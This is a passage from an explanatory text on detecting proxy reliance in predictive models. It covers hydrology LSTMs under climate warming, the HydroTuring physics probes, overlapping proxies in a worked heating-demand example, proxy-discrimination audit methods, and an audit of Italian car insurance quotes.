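The standard LSTM's predicted river flow fell by nearly the same amount under both methods, as it would in a model that relies on temperature. Testing with Hamon's method alone would have revealed no problem, because the LSTM and the process-based models agreed under that method. The LSTM would have passed a test that checked only the direction of the change under either method.

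The comparison is slightly indirect because each column describes a separately trained copy of the model. A tester could measure reliance within one copy by changing temperature alone, then demand alone, then both, in the LSTM trained on Priestley–Taylor demand. Some response to temperature alone would be correct, since temperature also determines whether precipitation falls as snow and when the snow melts.

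### What the physical constraints changed

In the water-conserving LSTM, every millimetre of precipitation stays in one of the network's stores, flows into the river, or enters a "trash cell", which holds water that has left the basin without reaching the river. However, the network can send any amount of water to the trash cell, and training can base that amount on whatever improves the fit. The network can therefore conserve water perfectly and still use temperature to set the amount lost.

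Wi and Steinschneider added one rule to the last model in the table. If the trash cell receives more water than the day's evaporative demand, the excess goes back to the river. For example, if the network discards 3 millimetres on a day when demand is 2, the river gets 1 millimetre back. The rule limits the effect of the temperature shortcut, and the model's losses fell to roughly those of the process-based models.

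The rule supplied part of the answer, so passing the test doesn't show that this network learned the role of demand from data. The water in its trash cell is better evidence. It followed satellite-based estimates of evaporation about as closely as HBV and SAC-SMA did, although none of the models had been trained on those estimates. Without the rule, the trash cell sometimes received two to five times the estimated evaporation. This check is not fully independent, because the satellite product also uses the Priestley–Taylor method.

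### Why the network trained on 531 basins lost 25 percent

The LSTM's error may have arisen because it was trained on too few warm places. Wi and Steinschneider therefore tested the national network from their 2022 study, which had been trained on basins as far south as latitude 26. That network is not given evaporative demand, but demand can largely be calculated from its temperature, sunlight and vapour pressure inputs. They raised vapour pressure along with temperature because the dataset derives one from the other.

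For 29 basins around the Great Lakes, the national network predicted a median flow loss of about 25 percent, which was 16 to 19 percentage points more than the process-based models predicted with Priestley–Taylor demand. So the network that had better predicted the direction of change in 2022 got the size of the change wrong.

To find out why, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of basins whose average precipitation differed by less than 1 percent. In pairs where one basin was 4 degrees warmer, that basin had about 20 percent less flow and about 20 percent more evaporative demand, but it also received about 9 percent more sunlight. Warming a basin by 4 degrees without adding sunlight would raise its evaporative demand by only 9 to 14 percent.

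The network's response therefore resembles the difference between a cool place and a warm, sunny one. The heating example had the same problem, because comparing cold houses with warm ones also meant comparing different latitudes. Adding more basins gave the network more examples of warm places, but those places were usually sunnier too, so it still lacked examples in which temperature and sunlight varied separately.

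The wider training set helped in other ways. Some fixed attributes, such as average temperature and the share of precipitation that falls as snow, should arguably change with the climate. When Wi and Steinschneider also updated these, the Great Lakes networks predicted more flow in 15 to 40 percent of basins, which is the wrong direction, while the national network's predictions stayed stable. The national network's predictions of how much earlier in the year the water would arrive were also closer to those of the process-based models.

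### Basins where warming raised the flow

Other researchers have found LSTMs that make the opposite error. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared an LSTM trained on 671 US basins with two simple process-based models. They chose 12 basins where all three models fitted the record well: four low and warm, four very high and cold, and four in between. They then separately raised precipitation by 10 percent and temperature by 1 degree.

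In the low, warm basins, all three models gave similar and sensible responses to the extra precipitation. When the air was one degree warmer, the process-based models predicted lower flow almost throughout, as expected, but the LSTM often predicted higher flow, especially during floods.

Reichert and colleagues considered whether the LSTM's response to warming might be right. A warmer climate changes vegetation and soil, and a network trained on hundreds of basins might have learned these effects, which the process-based models leave out. To test this, they retrained the LSTM on three sets of lower-lying basins, numbering 515, 361 and 211. With each smaller set, its response to warming moved closer to that of the process-based models. The network trained on the 211 lowest basins, all with average elevations below 300 metres, mostly predicted lower flow.

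The predicted effect of warming depended on which basins were in the training set, but accuracy could not show this because every version fitted the measured flows well. This dependence makes it less likely that the original LSTM had discovered something real about vegetation. It also shows that more training data can make a model's predicted response worse. In snowy basins, warmer air melts snow and temporarily raises the flow, and a network trained on all basins may apply some of that pattern to basins without snow. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the smaller training sets differed in both size and variety.

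The largest of these studies, *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026), covered 672 North American basins where an LSTM predicted flow well. It estimated how a brief, isolated rise in one input changed the simulated flow over the following days. In more than 70 percent of the basins fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell. The journal paper on the same experiment, *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, warns that such errors could make forecasts less reliable during extreme weather. Its summary gives the example of a heatwave without rain that makes the network predict higher flow.

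In snowy basins, where temperature drives snowmelt, the network often did the reverse and used evaporative demand as a proxy for temperature, as if demand were melting the snow. A test that considers only temperature as a possible proxy would miss this.

Bayati and colleagues list several plausible causes, including training on snowy and rainy basins together, and the seasons, which make many inputs rise and fall at the same time. Their 70 percent figure is the share of basins where the response had the wrong sign. It does not measure how large the errors were.

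These rises in flow are consistent with the excessive losses around the Great Lakes, because temperature is correlated both with evaporation, which lowers flow, and with snowmelt, which raises it. A network that relies on temperature can therefore err in either direction, depending on its training basins and other inputs. The direction may also depend on how long the warming lasts. A network could predict higher flow for a few days after a warm spell but lower flow over a year of warmer air, so a tester should try both.

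### Basin attributes as identifiers of place

A basin's fixed attributes can also act as proxies. Hydrologists include soil type and forest cover hoping the network will learn how soil and trees affect flow. But with 27 attributes, nearly every basin has a unique combination, which the network could use to identify the basin and recall how its river behaves.

Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025), in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, trained three versions of an LSTM on 531 US basins. One received 27 physical attributes, another received averages and standard deviations of each basin's weather, and a third received no fixed attributes. Both kinds of fixed attribute greatly improved predictions for other years in the training basins, but most of that advantage disappeared in new basins. If the network had mainly learned general effects of soil and vegetation, the physical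 attributes should have remained useful there.

Heudorfer and colleagues then simulated deforestation. For 63 basins where losing trees should increase the flow, they halved the forest fraction and lowered two measures of leaf cover by 18 percent, without retraining the network. Predicted flow rose by 6.9 percent on average but fell in 43 percent of the basins. The paper cites a large review of field studies that found no case of flow falling after forest loss. Only two of five copies of the network, trained with different random seeds, showed a statistically significant increase.

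Poudel and Steinschneider (2026), in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, separated two ways attributes can identify a place. They used hybrid models, in which a neural network uses the attributes to set HBV's parameters. They trained one version on the true attributes, one on latitude and longitude alone, and one on attributes shuffled between basins. The next table gives median scores for the simpler of their two networks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow.

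| Attributes supplied | Training basins, other years | New basins |
|---|---|---|
| True attributes | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Latitude and longitude only | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Attributes of another basin | 0.68 | 0.47 |

In the training basins, a wrong but consistent set of attributes worked almost as well as the true one, so the network may use the attributes largely to tell basins apart. In new basins, coordinates alone worked almost as well as the full description of climate, terrain, rock, soil and land cover. Nearby basins tend to resemble each other, so a network can do well by learning what rivers in each part of the country are like.

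Like other comparisons of retrained models, this one doesn't directly measure what the version with true attributes uses. Poudel and Steinschneider acknowledge that the model may also contain some real physical knowledge. The deforestation test is more direct evidence because it edits the inputs of a fixed network. Both results are reasons for caution when using such a model to predict the effects of logging or applying it far from its training basins.

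### A shared set of tests

Li and colleagues built HydroTuring, released in November 2026, to test many river-flow models in the same way. To show why accuracy is not enough, they first fitted two simple models to the same flow record, one that conserved water and one that lost 15 percent of its water to a hidden leak. The first scored 0.97 and the second 0.93 on the scale used in the previous table, and a common guideline rates both scores as very good.

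HydroTuring uses 37 tests, called probes, to check whether models conserve mass, energy and momentum. Eighteen of them compare two or more runs of the same case. In the warming probe, for example, one run uses the original weather and the others use the same rain with air 3 degrees warmer or cooler. Each probe generates new weather so that a model can't have memorised the case, and records the random seed so that other researchers can reproduce it.

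The developers checked the probes on 18 models that obey the relevant laws exactly and 59 with a deliberate fault. Every probe has to pass the exact models and fail the faulty ones for the intended reason. The checks also showed how many cases a probe needs. One faulty model could never produce more than 25 millimetres of runoff in a day, yet it passed the extreme-rain probe on 4 of 10 random seeds. When a model had to pass on all three of the seeds chosen, 116 of the 120 possible combinations exposed the fault.

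Li and colleagues then tested 32 models, including a released version of an LSTM from the research behind a global flood-forecasting system. It reports only river flow, so just 11 probes applied. It passed five and failed these six:

| Change to the input | Requirement | LSTM's result |
|---|---|---|
| Air 3 degrees warmer or cooler | Runoff changes by at least 0.10 of the change in demand, in the opposite direction | 0.088 |
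| Largest storm made up to 10 times larger | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% |
| No rain for two years | Runoff declines | Stays near 0.3 mm a day |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Total runoff changes by no more than 5% of the rain | Changes by 8.4% |
| A 120 mm storm added | Runoff never falls below the original run | Falls 0.18 mm a day below it |
| Hourly weather instead of daily | Runoff volumes agree within 10% | Differ by 73.8% of precipitation |

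The hourly failure occurs because the network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treats each hour as a day. Users can avoid this by giving it daily data. The extreme-rain failure is more serious for a flood model. The test basin's soil can hold at most 320 millimetres of water, but the network predicted that only 35 of 526 millimetres of added rain would run off.

The networks narrowly failed the warming test. Runoff moved in the right direction on all five seeds, but on three it changed by less than the required 0.10. An exact model's runoff changed by 0.20 on the same probe. Because the test only sets a minimum change, it does not detect networks that lose too much water, as the Great Lakes LSTM did.

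The response became stronger when Li and colleagues also updated the basin's fixed climate attributes to match the warmer weather. Part of the network's sensitivity to climate therefore came through those attributes, and a test that warms only the daily weather will miss it. But updating the attributes made the Great Lakes networks less realistic, so it is best to report results with and without the update.

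Process-based models passed 76 percent of their scored probes and AI models passed 74 percent. These similar rates do not show that the two kinds are equally sound, because the seven AI models included five saved stages from the training of one water-conserving network, and different models were tested with different probes. All five stages balanced their water budgets almost perfectly, but an early one failed two other probes and a late one failed six. The developers suggest using the probes, along with accuracy, to choose which stage of training to keep.

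The process-based models also had serious failures. One probe withdrew 380 millimetres of water for irrigation over ten years, but 20 of the 27 scored models showed no change in any part of their water budgets. In another probe, three process-based models simulated more evaporation than atmospheric demand allowed, one of them by 27 percent.

Of the 1,184 combinations of model and probe, 49 percent have no score, mostly because the model does not output the necessary quantities. A model with fewer outputs therefore has fewer chances to fail. For example, the flood-forecasting LSTM does not output evaporation or stored water, so nobody can check whether its water budget balances.

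HydroTuring's basin and weather are also artificial. Li and colleagues had to derive some of the LSTM's inputs from others and fill in typical values for the rest. They acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a model violates physics or is being tested on inputs far from its training data. They plan to add tests on real basins.

### Are the reference models right?

The Great Lakes experiment supports two conclusions that depend on the reference models to different degrees. The first is that the LSTM relies on temperature where it should use evaporative demand. Its predicted losses hardly changed when demand did, which is a fault whichever formula for demand is better. The second is that a 20 percent loss is too large, which holds only if the 6 to 9 percent from the process-based models is about right.

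Agreement between the three process-based models is weaker support for that range than it may seem. All three calculate evaporation from the demand that hydrologists give them, so they all predict smaller losses when demand rises less. Wi and Steinschneider note that, among formulas for this demand, Hamon is near the upper end of sensitivity to temperature and Priestley–Taylor is near the lower end. If the best estimate of demand lies between them, the true loss is probably more than 6 to 9 percent, which would make the LSTM's error smaller than it appears. Wi and Steinschneider also assumed that sunlight would stay the same and that the basins would not change in other ways.

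With Priestley–Taylor demand, the process-based models HBV and HYMOD mostly predicted that warming would increase flow during dry periods, while SAC-SMA, also process-based, predicted a decrease. The networks also predicted a decrease, but this can't count for or against them because the process-based models used as references differed on the direction.

*Functional relationships reveal differences in the water cycle representation* compares how global water models relate rain and radiation to evaporation, groundwater and runoff. It finds that these larger models also differ strongly from one another, and that scientific understanding is especially uncertain for energy balance processes, which include evaporation. HydroTuring's exact models conserve water, but a model can do that and still evaporate the wrong amount.

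Reichert and colleagues point out that the results would be hardest to interpret if all the models' predictions agreed with each other but contradicted the experts, because the models might share a fault or the experts might have overlooked something. Their own case was easier, because the LSTM's predictions differed from those of the other models and from those of retrained copies of itself. The variation between retrained copies is a reason to distrust the LSTM's predicted response to warming, even without a perfect reference.

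Measured flows could provide a better standard for how much flow should change with warming. The comparison of basin pairs could not separate the effects of temperature and sunlight, because the warmer basins were also sunnier. A researcher could instead match basins on both precipitation and sunlight, then see how flow differs with temperature. Few such pairs may exist, and they may still differ in soil and vegetation, but the estimate would not depend on a formula for evaporative demand.

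## Reliance that single-input changes miss because proxies overlap

The flood-forecasting LSTM received climate information through both the daily weather and the basin's fixed attributes. Models often receive location through several inputs too, such as coordinates, a postcode and a sales region. A model can then depend heavily on location even though changing any one of those inputs doesn't change its predictions.

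### Two copies of the same location

Suppose the energy supplier's data also include a postal-region code r, which equals the latitude l in every training row. Model E predicts the larger of 3l − 90 and 3r − 90. It fits the training rows perfectly and, like model B, ignores temperature. The table compares it with model F, whose formula is 60 − 3t + 10l − 10r. The house starts at l = 50, r = 50 and t = 0.

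| Edit | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| l = 45 | 60 | 10 |
| r = 45 | 60 | 110 |
| l = 45 and r = 45 | 45 | 60 |
| l = 52 | 66 | 80 |
| t = 5 | 60 | 45 |

When the tester lowers only latitude or only the region code, E still gets 60 from the other input. Lowering both gives 45, so E does use location, but someone who tried only the two single-input edits would conclude that it doesn't.

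Other edits can reveal E's reliance on location. Its prediction doesn't fall when the day is warmer, so it must be using something other than temperature to predict which houses need more heating. Raising latitude to 52 also changes the prediction, so it is worth editing inputs in both directions. But a third copy of the location can hide the effect in both directions. Suppose the data include a matching code for the nearest weather station, and the model takes the middle of the three values. Changing any one of them, up or down, leaves the other two at 60, so the prediction stays at 60. The tester has to change two of them to see an effect.

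Few models contain a rule like this, but a cut-off can have the same effect in an ordinary model. The model 1.5l + 1.5r − 90 splits the weight equally between the two copies, and the supplier adds a surcharge when the prediction is above 51. Lowering either input from 50 to 45 reduces the prediction from 60 to 52.5, so the surcharge still applies. Lowering both reduces the prediction to 45, which removes the surcharge. With more copies, changing one hardly affects the prediction itself. If ten inputs share the same total weight equally, lowering one by 5 degrees changes the prediction by only 1.5, which a tester might dismiss as noise.

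### Effects that cancel in real cases

Model F has the opposite problem. Because l and r are equal in the data, 10l and −10r cancel, and F makes the same predictions as model A. But raising latitude alone from 50 to 52 increases F's prediction by 20, compared with 6 for model B. A tester would conclude that F depends more on latitude than B does, even though the effect doesn't occur for houses whose region code matches their latitude.

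The result is still useful because F's prediction will be wrong by 10 kilowatt-hours per degree of mismatch if someone mistypes a postcode or the post office redraws its regions. The tester should report that F is sensitive to inconsistent records, not that it relies on location.

*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) shows conflicting effects cancelling in a simulation of two correlated inputs. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, and the importance of the pair is the average absolute size of their combined contribution. That importance fell to zero as the correlation rose toward 1.

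### Editing the inputs as a group

Moving l and r together avoids both mistakes. It is also more realistic than moving one, since no house is both at latitude 45 and in region 50. The tester can calculate the reliance shift for a group of inputs by letting z in the formula stand for all the location inputs. The edited cases may still lie far from the data because the temperature stays the same, so the tester has to check data support as before.

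*Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) describes Quantitative Input Influence, an established measure that replaces a set of inputs with values drawn from the data, records the effect on the model's output, and divides the credit among inputs using the same averaging as SHAP. The calculation is slow because both the effect of each set and the averaging take many model runs.

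Pinterest edits groups of inputs to find ones its recommendation models don't need. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) started with 189 groups. Shuffling the values of any one of these groups alone had not made the model worse at predicting closeups, a type of user action. They then shuffled the groups cumulatively, starting with the least important. Of the 176 steps that changed accuracy, 68 lowered it, so the model was relying on some of these groups once others had been shuffled.

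Arun and colleagues found that a single group's contribution depended on the order of shuffling, and only 53 of 176 groups improved accuracy in all 20 orders they tried. The combined effect of all 189 was much more stable. This makes sense where the model reads the same input in two places. For one such input, the estimates for the two copies had opposite signs, and the researchers conclude that only the joint effect is well defined.

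The result also depends on which output is measured. Shuffling all 189 groups improved accuracy on closeups by about 3 percent, but lowered one measure of accuracy on click-throughs by nearly 4 percent. A tester should therefore repeat a group edit for every output that people use.

Once a group edit has shown an effect, the tester can restore each input separately. In model E, restoring either l or r brings the prediction back from 45 to 60, so each is enough by itself. For a group of ten inputs, this takes 11 edited versions of the case, compared with 1,023 for every possible combination. It identifies any input that can maintain the original prediction alone, but it doesn't reveal every interaction.

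### Finding out which inputs belong together

A group edit misses any copy that the tester leaves out. If the tester didn't notice the region code in model E, the "group" would be latitude alone. The tester can identify some members of a group from their names but has to search for others.

One way to find overlapping proxies is to predict the suspected proxy from the remaining inputs. If a simple model can predict latitude from the region code, the two belong in the same group. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) builds a full test on this idea. It changes the data as little as possible until the other inputs no longer predict the chosen one, then runs the original model on the altered data. It attributes any loss of accuracy to the removed information. The tester doesn't need access to the model's code, but needs a method that can learn how the inputs are related.

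In the heating data, temperature predicts latitude just as well as the region code does. Removing all information about latitude would therefore also remove the temperature information, and model A would lose accuracy although it never uses latitude. Including temperature in the group edit would cause a similar problem, because moving all three inputs together keeps the house on the training line, where every model agrees. The group should contain the stand-ins for location but not the input that the model is supposed to use. The tester needs to know the subject to tell these apart, because correlations aren't enough to distinguish them.

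Checking inputs one at a time can also miss combinations. Suppose a minority lives north-east and south-west of a town centre and everyone else lives in the other two quarters, with each group split evenly between its two quarters. Knowing only whether someone lives north or south, or only whether they live east or west, doesn't help predict their group, but knowing both identifies it exactly. Sharma calls such sets "complex proxies" and built synthetic data with two columns that form one. Neither column by itself counts as a proxy under Sharma's test.

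### Why nobody can test every group

A model with d inputs has 2ᵈ − 1 possible groups of inputs. At Pinterest, Arun and colleagues set up shuffling tests to share the loading of the model and data, so each additional test on 3 million rows takes 41 seconds. The table uses that time for a model with 50 inputs.

| Groups tested | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | 50 | 34 minutes |
| Pairs | 1,225 | 14 hours |
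| Threes | 19,600 | 9 days |
| Fives | 2,118,760 | 2.8 years |
| All groups | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.5 billion years |

Smaller datasets would make each test faster, but the number of groups to test would still double with every added input. Testing only single inputs and pairs can also miss reliance. If a model uses the median of five copies of the location, its output changes only when the tester edits at least three of them.

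Testers have to choose which groups of inputs to change together, using knowledge of the data and predictions of the proxy from other inputs. If they find no effect, they can report only that the model does not depend on those groups for the sizes of edit they tested. The same limit applies to an audit that neutralises a list of known proxies, as one hiring audit does.

### Dropping the named proxy

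Developers who find a proxy often remove it and retrain, but this doesn't end the reliance if another input carries the same information. Suppose lightly penalised ridge regression predicts heating demand from temperature (t), latitude (l) and the region code (r). Each input gets a third of the weight, or 1 kilowatt-hour per degree. After the supplier drops latitude and retrains, temperature and the region code get 1.5 each, so reliance on the region code rises by half. A 5-degree warming now lowers the prediction by 7.5 kilowatt-hours, up from 5, but it would lower it by 15 if the model used only temperature.

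*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves a more general version for linear models that fit the data with the smallest possible weights. Removing one misleading input can increase the weight on another, which makes the model more sensitive to changes in that second input.

The same thing happens with protected attributes. Lawyers and computer scientists call the remaining copies "redundant encodings". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of a bank whose data leave out skin colour but include postcodes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that gender may be apparent from a single item, such as the name on a résumé, or only from a combination, such as someone's browsing history. In the second case, there may be no single input to remove.

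Removing an input also lowers accuracy when the input carries legitimate information. In Californian census data, Sharma found that the lowest levels of education indicated one racial group. Removing education from a model of income lowered its AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma's alternative adds a correction, calculated from the person's other features, that makes education less revealing of race. Depending on the strength of the correction, one version kept between 51 and 89 percent of the accuracy that education had contributed. But the correction limits what education reveals by itself, and a model might still infer the group from several inputs together.

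Retraining without the whole group is more thorough, but it still mainly measures whether accurate predictions require the group. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, under squared error, retraining without an input estimates the same quantity as resampling it conditional on the others. That quantity is how much the input improves prediction beyond what the other inputs provide. In the heating data, it is zero even for l and r together, since temperature can replace them.

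The retrained model is more useful as a comparison. Without l and r, it has to use temperature, so it predicts 45 for the house at latitude 50 on a 5-degree day, whereas model E predicts 60. The gap shows that E was using something other than temperature. The main drawback is time, because each retraining at Pinterest typically takes days. Comparing retrained models can also miss differences. For a search model with 111 inputs, Arun and colleagues retrained versions without 32, 48 and 59 of them. All three did as well as the original in offline tests, but a live trial with users ruled out the smallest model.

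### Looking for proxies inside the model

An auditor who can read the model's code can examine its intermediate calculations as well as its inputs. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) calls these calculations components and says that a model has proxy use if at least one component meets two conditions.

- **Association:** the component's output P is closely related to the protected attribute Z. The measure is 1 − [H(P|Z) + H(Z|P)]/H(P, Z), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent.
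- **Influence:** the component affects the decision. The measure is the probability that the decision changes when the component receives its value from another randomly chosen person.

The measure of association has to work in both directions. With enough inputs, all of them together could predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way measure would flag nearly every model.

The search cuts out each sub-expression in the model's code in turn, calculates both measures, and reports the sub-expression if both exceed thresholds the auditor chose. In model E, for example, it would replace 3l − 90 with its value for another house. The prediction changes whenever the other house is further north, which is about half the time, so the search finds the influence that lowering latitude missed.

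Changing inputs can't always show what a component stands for. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to infer race and hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. If half of each racial group is keen to borrow, the bank can make offers to keen applicants in white areas and uninterested ones in black areas, so that both groups receive offers at the same rate. Changing the zip code reverses every decision, but the average change is zero. A second bank lends in one white area and one black area. Changing the zip code alters its decisions too, but its rule for choosing areas is unrelated to race, so the association measure distinguishes it from the first bank.

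Datta and colleagues tried the search on a decision tree trained on US census data without gender, treating its income predictions as loan decisions. The tree's first condition was on relationship status, whose values include husband and wife. Their repair program replaced a different condition, on education, with a constant. The relationship status condition stayed in the tree but had much less influence. In a credit dataset of 125 people, a whole tree had an association with gender of 0.005, while its first condition, joblessness, had 0.020. With so few people, some of that difference could be chance. A lender might also be able to justify using joblessness, and Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether such a use is acceptable.

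The search needs the model's code and a representative dataset that includes the protected attribute, which many companies don't collect. In the worst case, the number of components grows exponentially, and deep neural networks are far too large to search this way. The search can also miss a proxy that is spread over many separate expressions, each with little influence. Its result also depends on how the program is written. The formula 60 − 3t + 10l − 10l always equals 60 − 3t, but the search could treat one of the 10l terms as a component and find it influential. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs could satisfy all four properties they wanted, so they accepted this dependence on the code.

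### Components of a linear model

For linear regression, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a way to search combinations of inputs without listing them. If the model is Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is any

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

An α of 0.5 includes half of an input's term. Fractions are allowed because part of a term is sometimes a stronger proxy than all or none of it. Association is the squared correlation between component P and the protected attribute, and influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ). The program searches for the most influential component whose association is at least a chosen threshold. The exact problem is hard to solve reliably, so Yeom and colleagues also use an approximation that overestimates influence. This can produce false positives, but if the search finds nothing,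 the model has no proxy above the thresholds. Each search took less than a second.

Yeom and colleagues applied it to two law-enforcement datasets. One came from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police list that scores each person's risk of involvement in a shooting. They didn't have the model that produced the scores, so they fitted a linear regression to the scores of about 290,000 people, using the same eight inputs. The regression explained about 80 percent of the variation. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, the strongest had an influence of 0.23, but when the threshold was raised to 0.05, the strongest had an influence below 0.01. When they treated gang membership as a legitimate input, no remaining component had an association as high as 0.033. This is fairly good evidence that the linear part of the score contains no strong proxy for race, but the unexplained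 20 percent could still contain one.

The other dataset covered 1,994 US communities. Yeom and colleagues trained their own model to predict violent crime from 90 inputs, after removing those that measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest association between any single input and this attribute was 0.73, but a component combining 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked inputs one at a time would have underestimated how well the model could track race. Exempting any one input made little difference, because others could take its place.

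Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning its variance was 14.5 times that of the model's predictions. The same cancellation occurs in model F, where the variance of the term 10l is 100/9, or about 11, times that of the predictions because −10r removes its effect. Such a component shows that the model contains large opposing terms, but it is little guide to the predictions for actual communities. The association between the whole model's predictions and race is more informative. It was 0.65, higher than the 0.48 association between actual crime rates and race.

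Both component methods would also flag model A in the heating example. Its only term, −3t, has an association of 1 with latitude and an influence of 1, though the model uses temperature as it should. This is why Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt an input, which in this example would be temperature.

### Defining proxy discrimination by intervention

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define the problem by what would happen if someone changed the proxy in the world. A predictor R has no proxy discrimination based on P if

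ℙ(R | do(P = p)) = ℙ(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Here do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p and letting everything it causes follow, as in a linked change.

In their linear example, the protected attribute A affects both the proxy P and another feature X, and P also affects X. The feature is X = αA + βP + N, where N is everything else that affects it, and the predictor is R = λ₁P + λ₂X. Setting P to p and substituting for X gives

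R = (λ₁ + λ₂β)p + λ₂(αA + N).

The proxy has no overall effect if λ₁ = −λ₂β. The predictor must then use the proxy directly to cancel the effect that arrives through X.

Suppose P is 1 for people who live in a certain district and 0 for everyone else, and living there lowers a person's credit score X by 20 points. The table shows what happens to two lending scores when someone moves into the district.

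| Lending score | Change the district only | Let the credit score follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1X | 0 | −2 |
| 0.1X + 2P | +2 | 0 |

The lending score that leaves out the district passes the single-input test but shows proxy discrimination under the causal definition. The score that includes the district fails the test but shows no proxy discrimination under that definition. Kilbertus and colleagues also define an individual version of proxy discrimination, which compares people with the same X. A fixed model is free of this individual version exactly when it has zero reliance on P. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the district's effect on credit scores is a disadvantage to correct or legitimate information about repayment.

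Removing the proxy is enough if it affects none of the model's other inputs. Otherwise, someone has to estimate β. Comparing average credit scores inside and outside the district generally won't estimate it correctly, because A affects both where people live and their scores. The definition also suits only proxies that should have no effect at all. If the supplier cancelled latitude's whole effect on heating predictions, including the part through temperature, every house in the training data would get the same prediction.

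The method depends on a correct diagram of what causes what. Kilbertus (2021) warns in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that an unmeasured common cause can make a supposedly fair predictor unfair in use, and develops tools to calculate how unfair it could become if the assumptions are wrong by a given amount. In the lending example, if living in the district actually lowered credit scores by only 10 points, the score 0.1X + 2P would favour its residents by 1 point.

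## Testing deployed systems from the outside: car insurance and hiring

In the lending example, the tester could set the district and the credit score separately, but someone outside the lender usually can't. They submit a form and read the answer, and the lender's software may change the data before it reaches the model and the result before it reaches them.

Suppose the energy supplier's website asks for a postcode, looks up the latitude and typical temperature there, and sends both to the model. A tester who changes the postcode to move the house from latitude 50 to 52 edits one field, but this changes both latitude and temperature. This linked change can't distinguish models A, B and C, because all three raise their predictions from 60 to 66. The test shows that the system responds to postcodes, but not whether the model uses latitude.

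### Between the form and the answer

Companies often add records that the customer never typed in. In a letter to insurers, Italy's insurance supervisor, IVASS (2023), explains that each request sent through the country's public price-comparison service already includes data from the insurers' association's databases and a supplier of vehicle data when it reaches an insurer. Some insurers searched the databases again with different keys, got conflicting information and wrongly replied that data were missing. From the outside, that reply looks as if the insurer had turned the driver away.

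Rules can also change the model's output. If the energy supplier's website never displays an estimate above 62, model B's rise from 60 to 66 looks like a rise of 2. The company may also replace its model between two queries, or show different versions to different visitors to see which sells more (an A/B test).

An outside test therefore measures the whole system's response. That is often what matters to a customer, who pays the quoted price no matter which part of the software produced it.

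### Nearly 20,000 Italian quotes

In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) tested insurers through a popular commercial comparison website that requires drivers to state their gender and birthplace. They used every combination of the following values.

| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| Gender | Woman, man |
| Birthplace | Milan, Rome, Naples, Romania, Ghana, Laos |
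| Age | 18, 25, 32 |
| City of residence | Milan, Rome, Naples |
| Car | New Fiat Panda with a small petrol engine, 2008 Fiat Bravo with a large diesel engine |
| Distance driven per year | 10,000 km, 30,000 km |
| Claims class | Best, 4, 9, 14, 18 (worst), no record |

This gives 2,592 profiles. Fabris and colleagues dropped 432 of them because 18-year-olds may not drive the more powerful car. The remaining 2,160 profiles all described employed, single, childless drivers. Over 17 days in July 2020, the website returned 19,608 annual quotes for these profiles from nine companies.

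For each combination of the other fields, the researchers ran the 12 versions that differed only in gender and birthplace as a block, one after another in random order. They also randomised the order of the blocks. If an insurer raised its prices halfway through the month, the change would rarely fall within a block, and the random order kept it from consistently favouring one birthplace.

To measure noise, they repeated the first query of a block at its end. Because of a design flaw, they did this only for the last 71 of the 180 blocks, so they did not measure the noise in the earlier ones. The repeats probably overstate the noise within a block slightly, because the two identical queries were further apart in time than most of the pairs.

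The next table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes for each driver. Positive numbers mean the first driver in the pair was quoted a higher price.

| Pair | Median difference | Middle 90% of differences | Pairs within €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome vs Milan | €7 | −€202 to €240 | 5% |
| Born in Naples vs Milan | €53 | −€50 to €331 | 6% |
| Born in Romania vs Milan | €39 | −€86 to €225 | 9% |
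| Born in Ghana vs Milan | €84 | −€48 to €521 | 5% |
| Born in Laos vs Milan | €78 | −€60 to €437 | 6% |
| Woman vs man | €0 | −€173 to €187 | 39% |
| Identical drivers | €0 | −€6 to €11 | 89% |

Changing the driver's birthplace changed nearly every result, usually in favour of drivers born in Milan. Changing gender also affected most results, but about equally often in each direction, so comparing average prices for women and men would have shown almost no difference.

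City of residence, age, car and claims class had much larger effects on average prices than birthplace or gender. Distance driven had little effect, perhaps because insurers can't easily check it.

### The €1,000 cases

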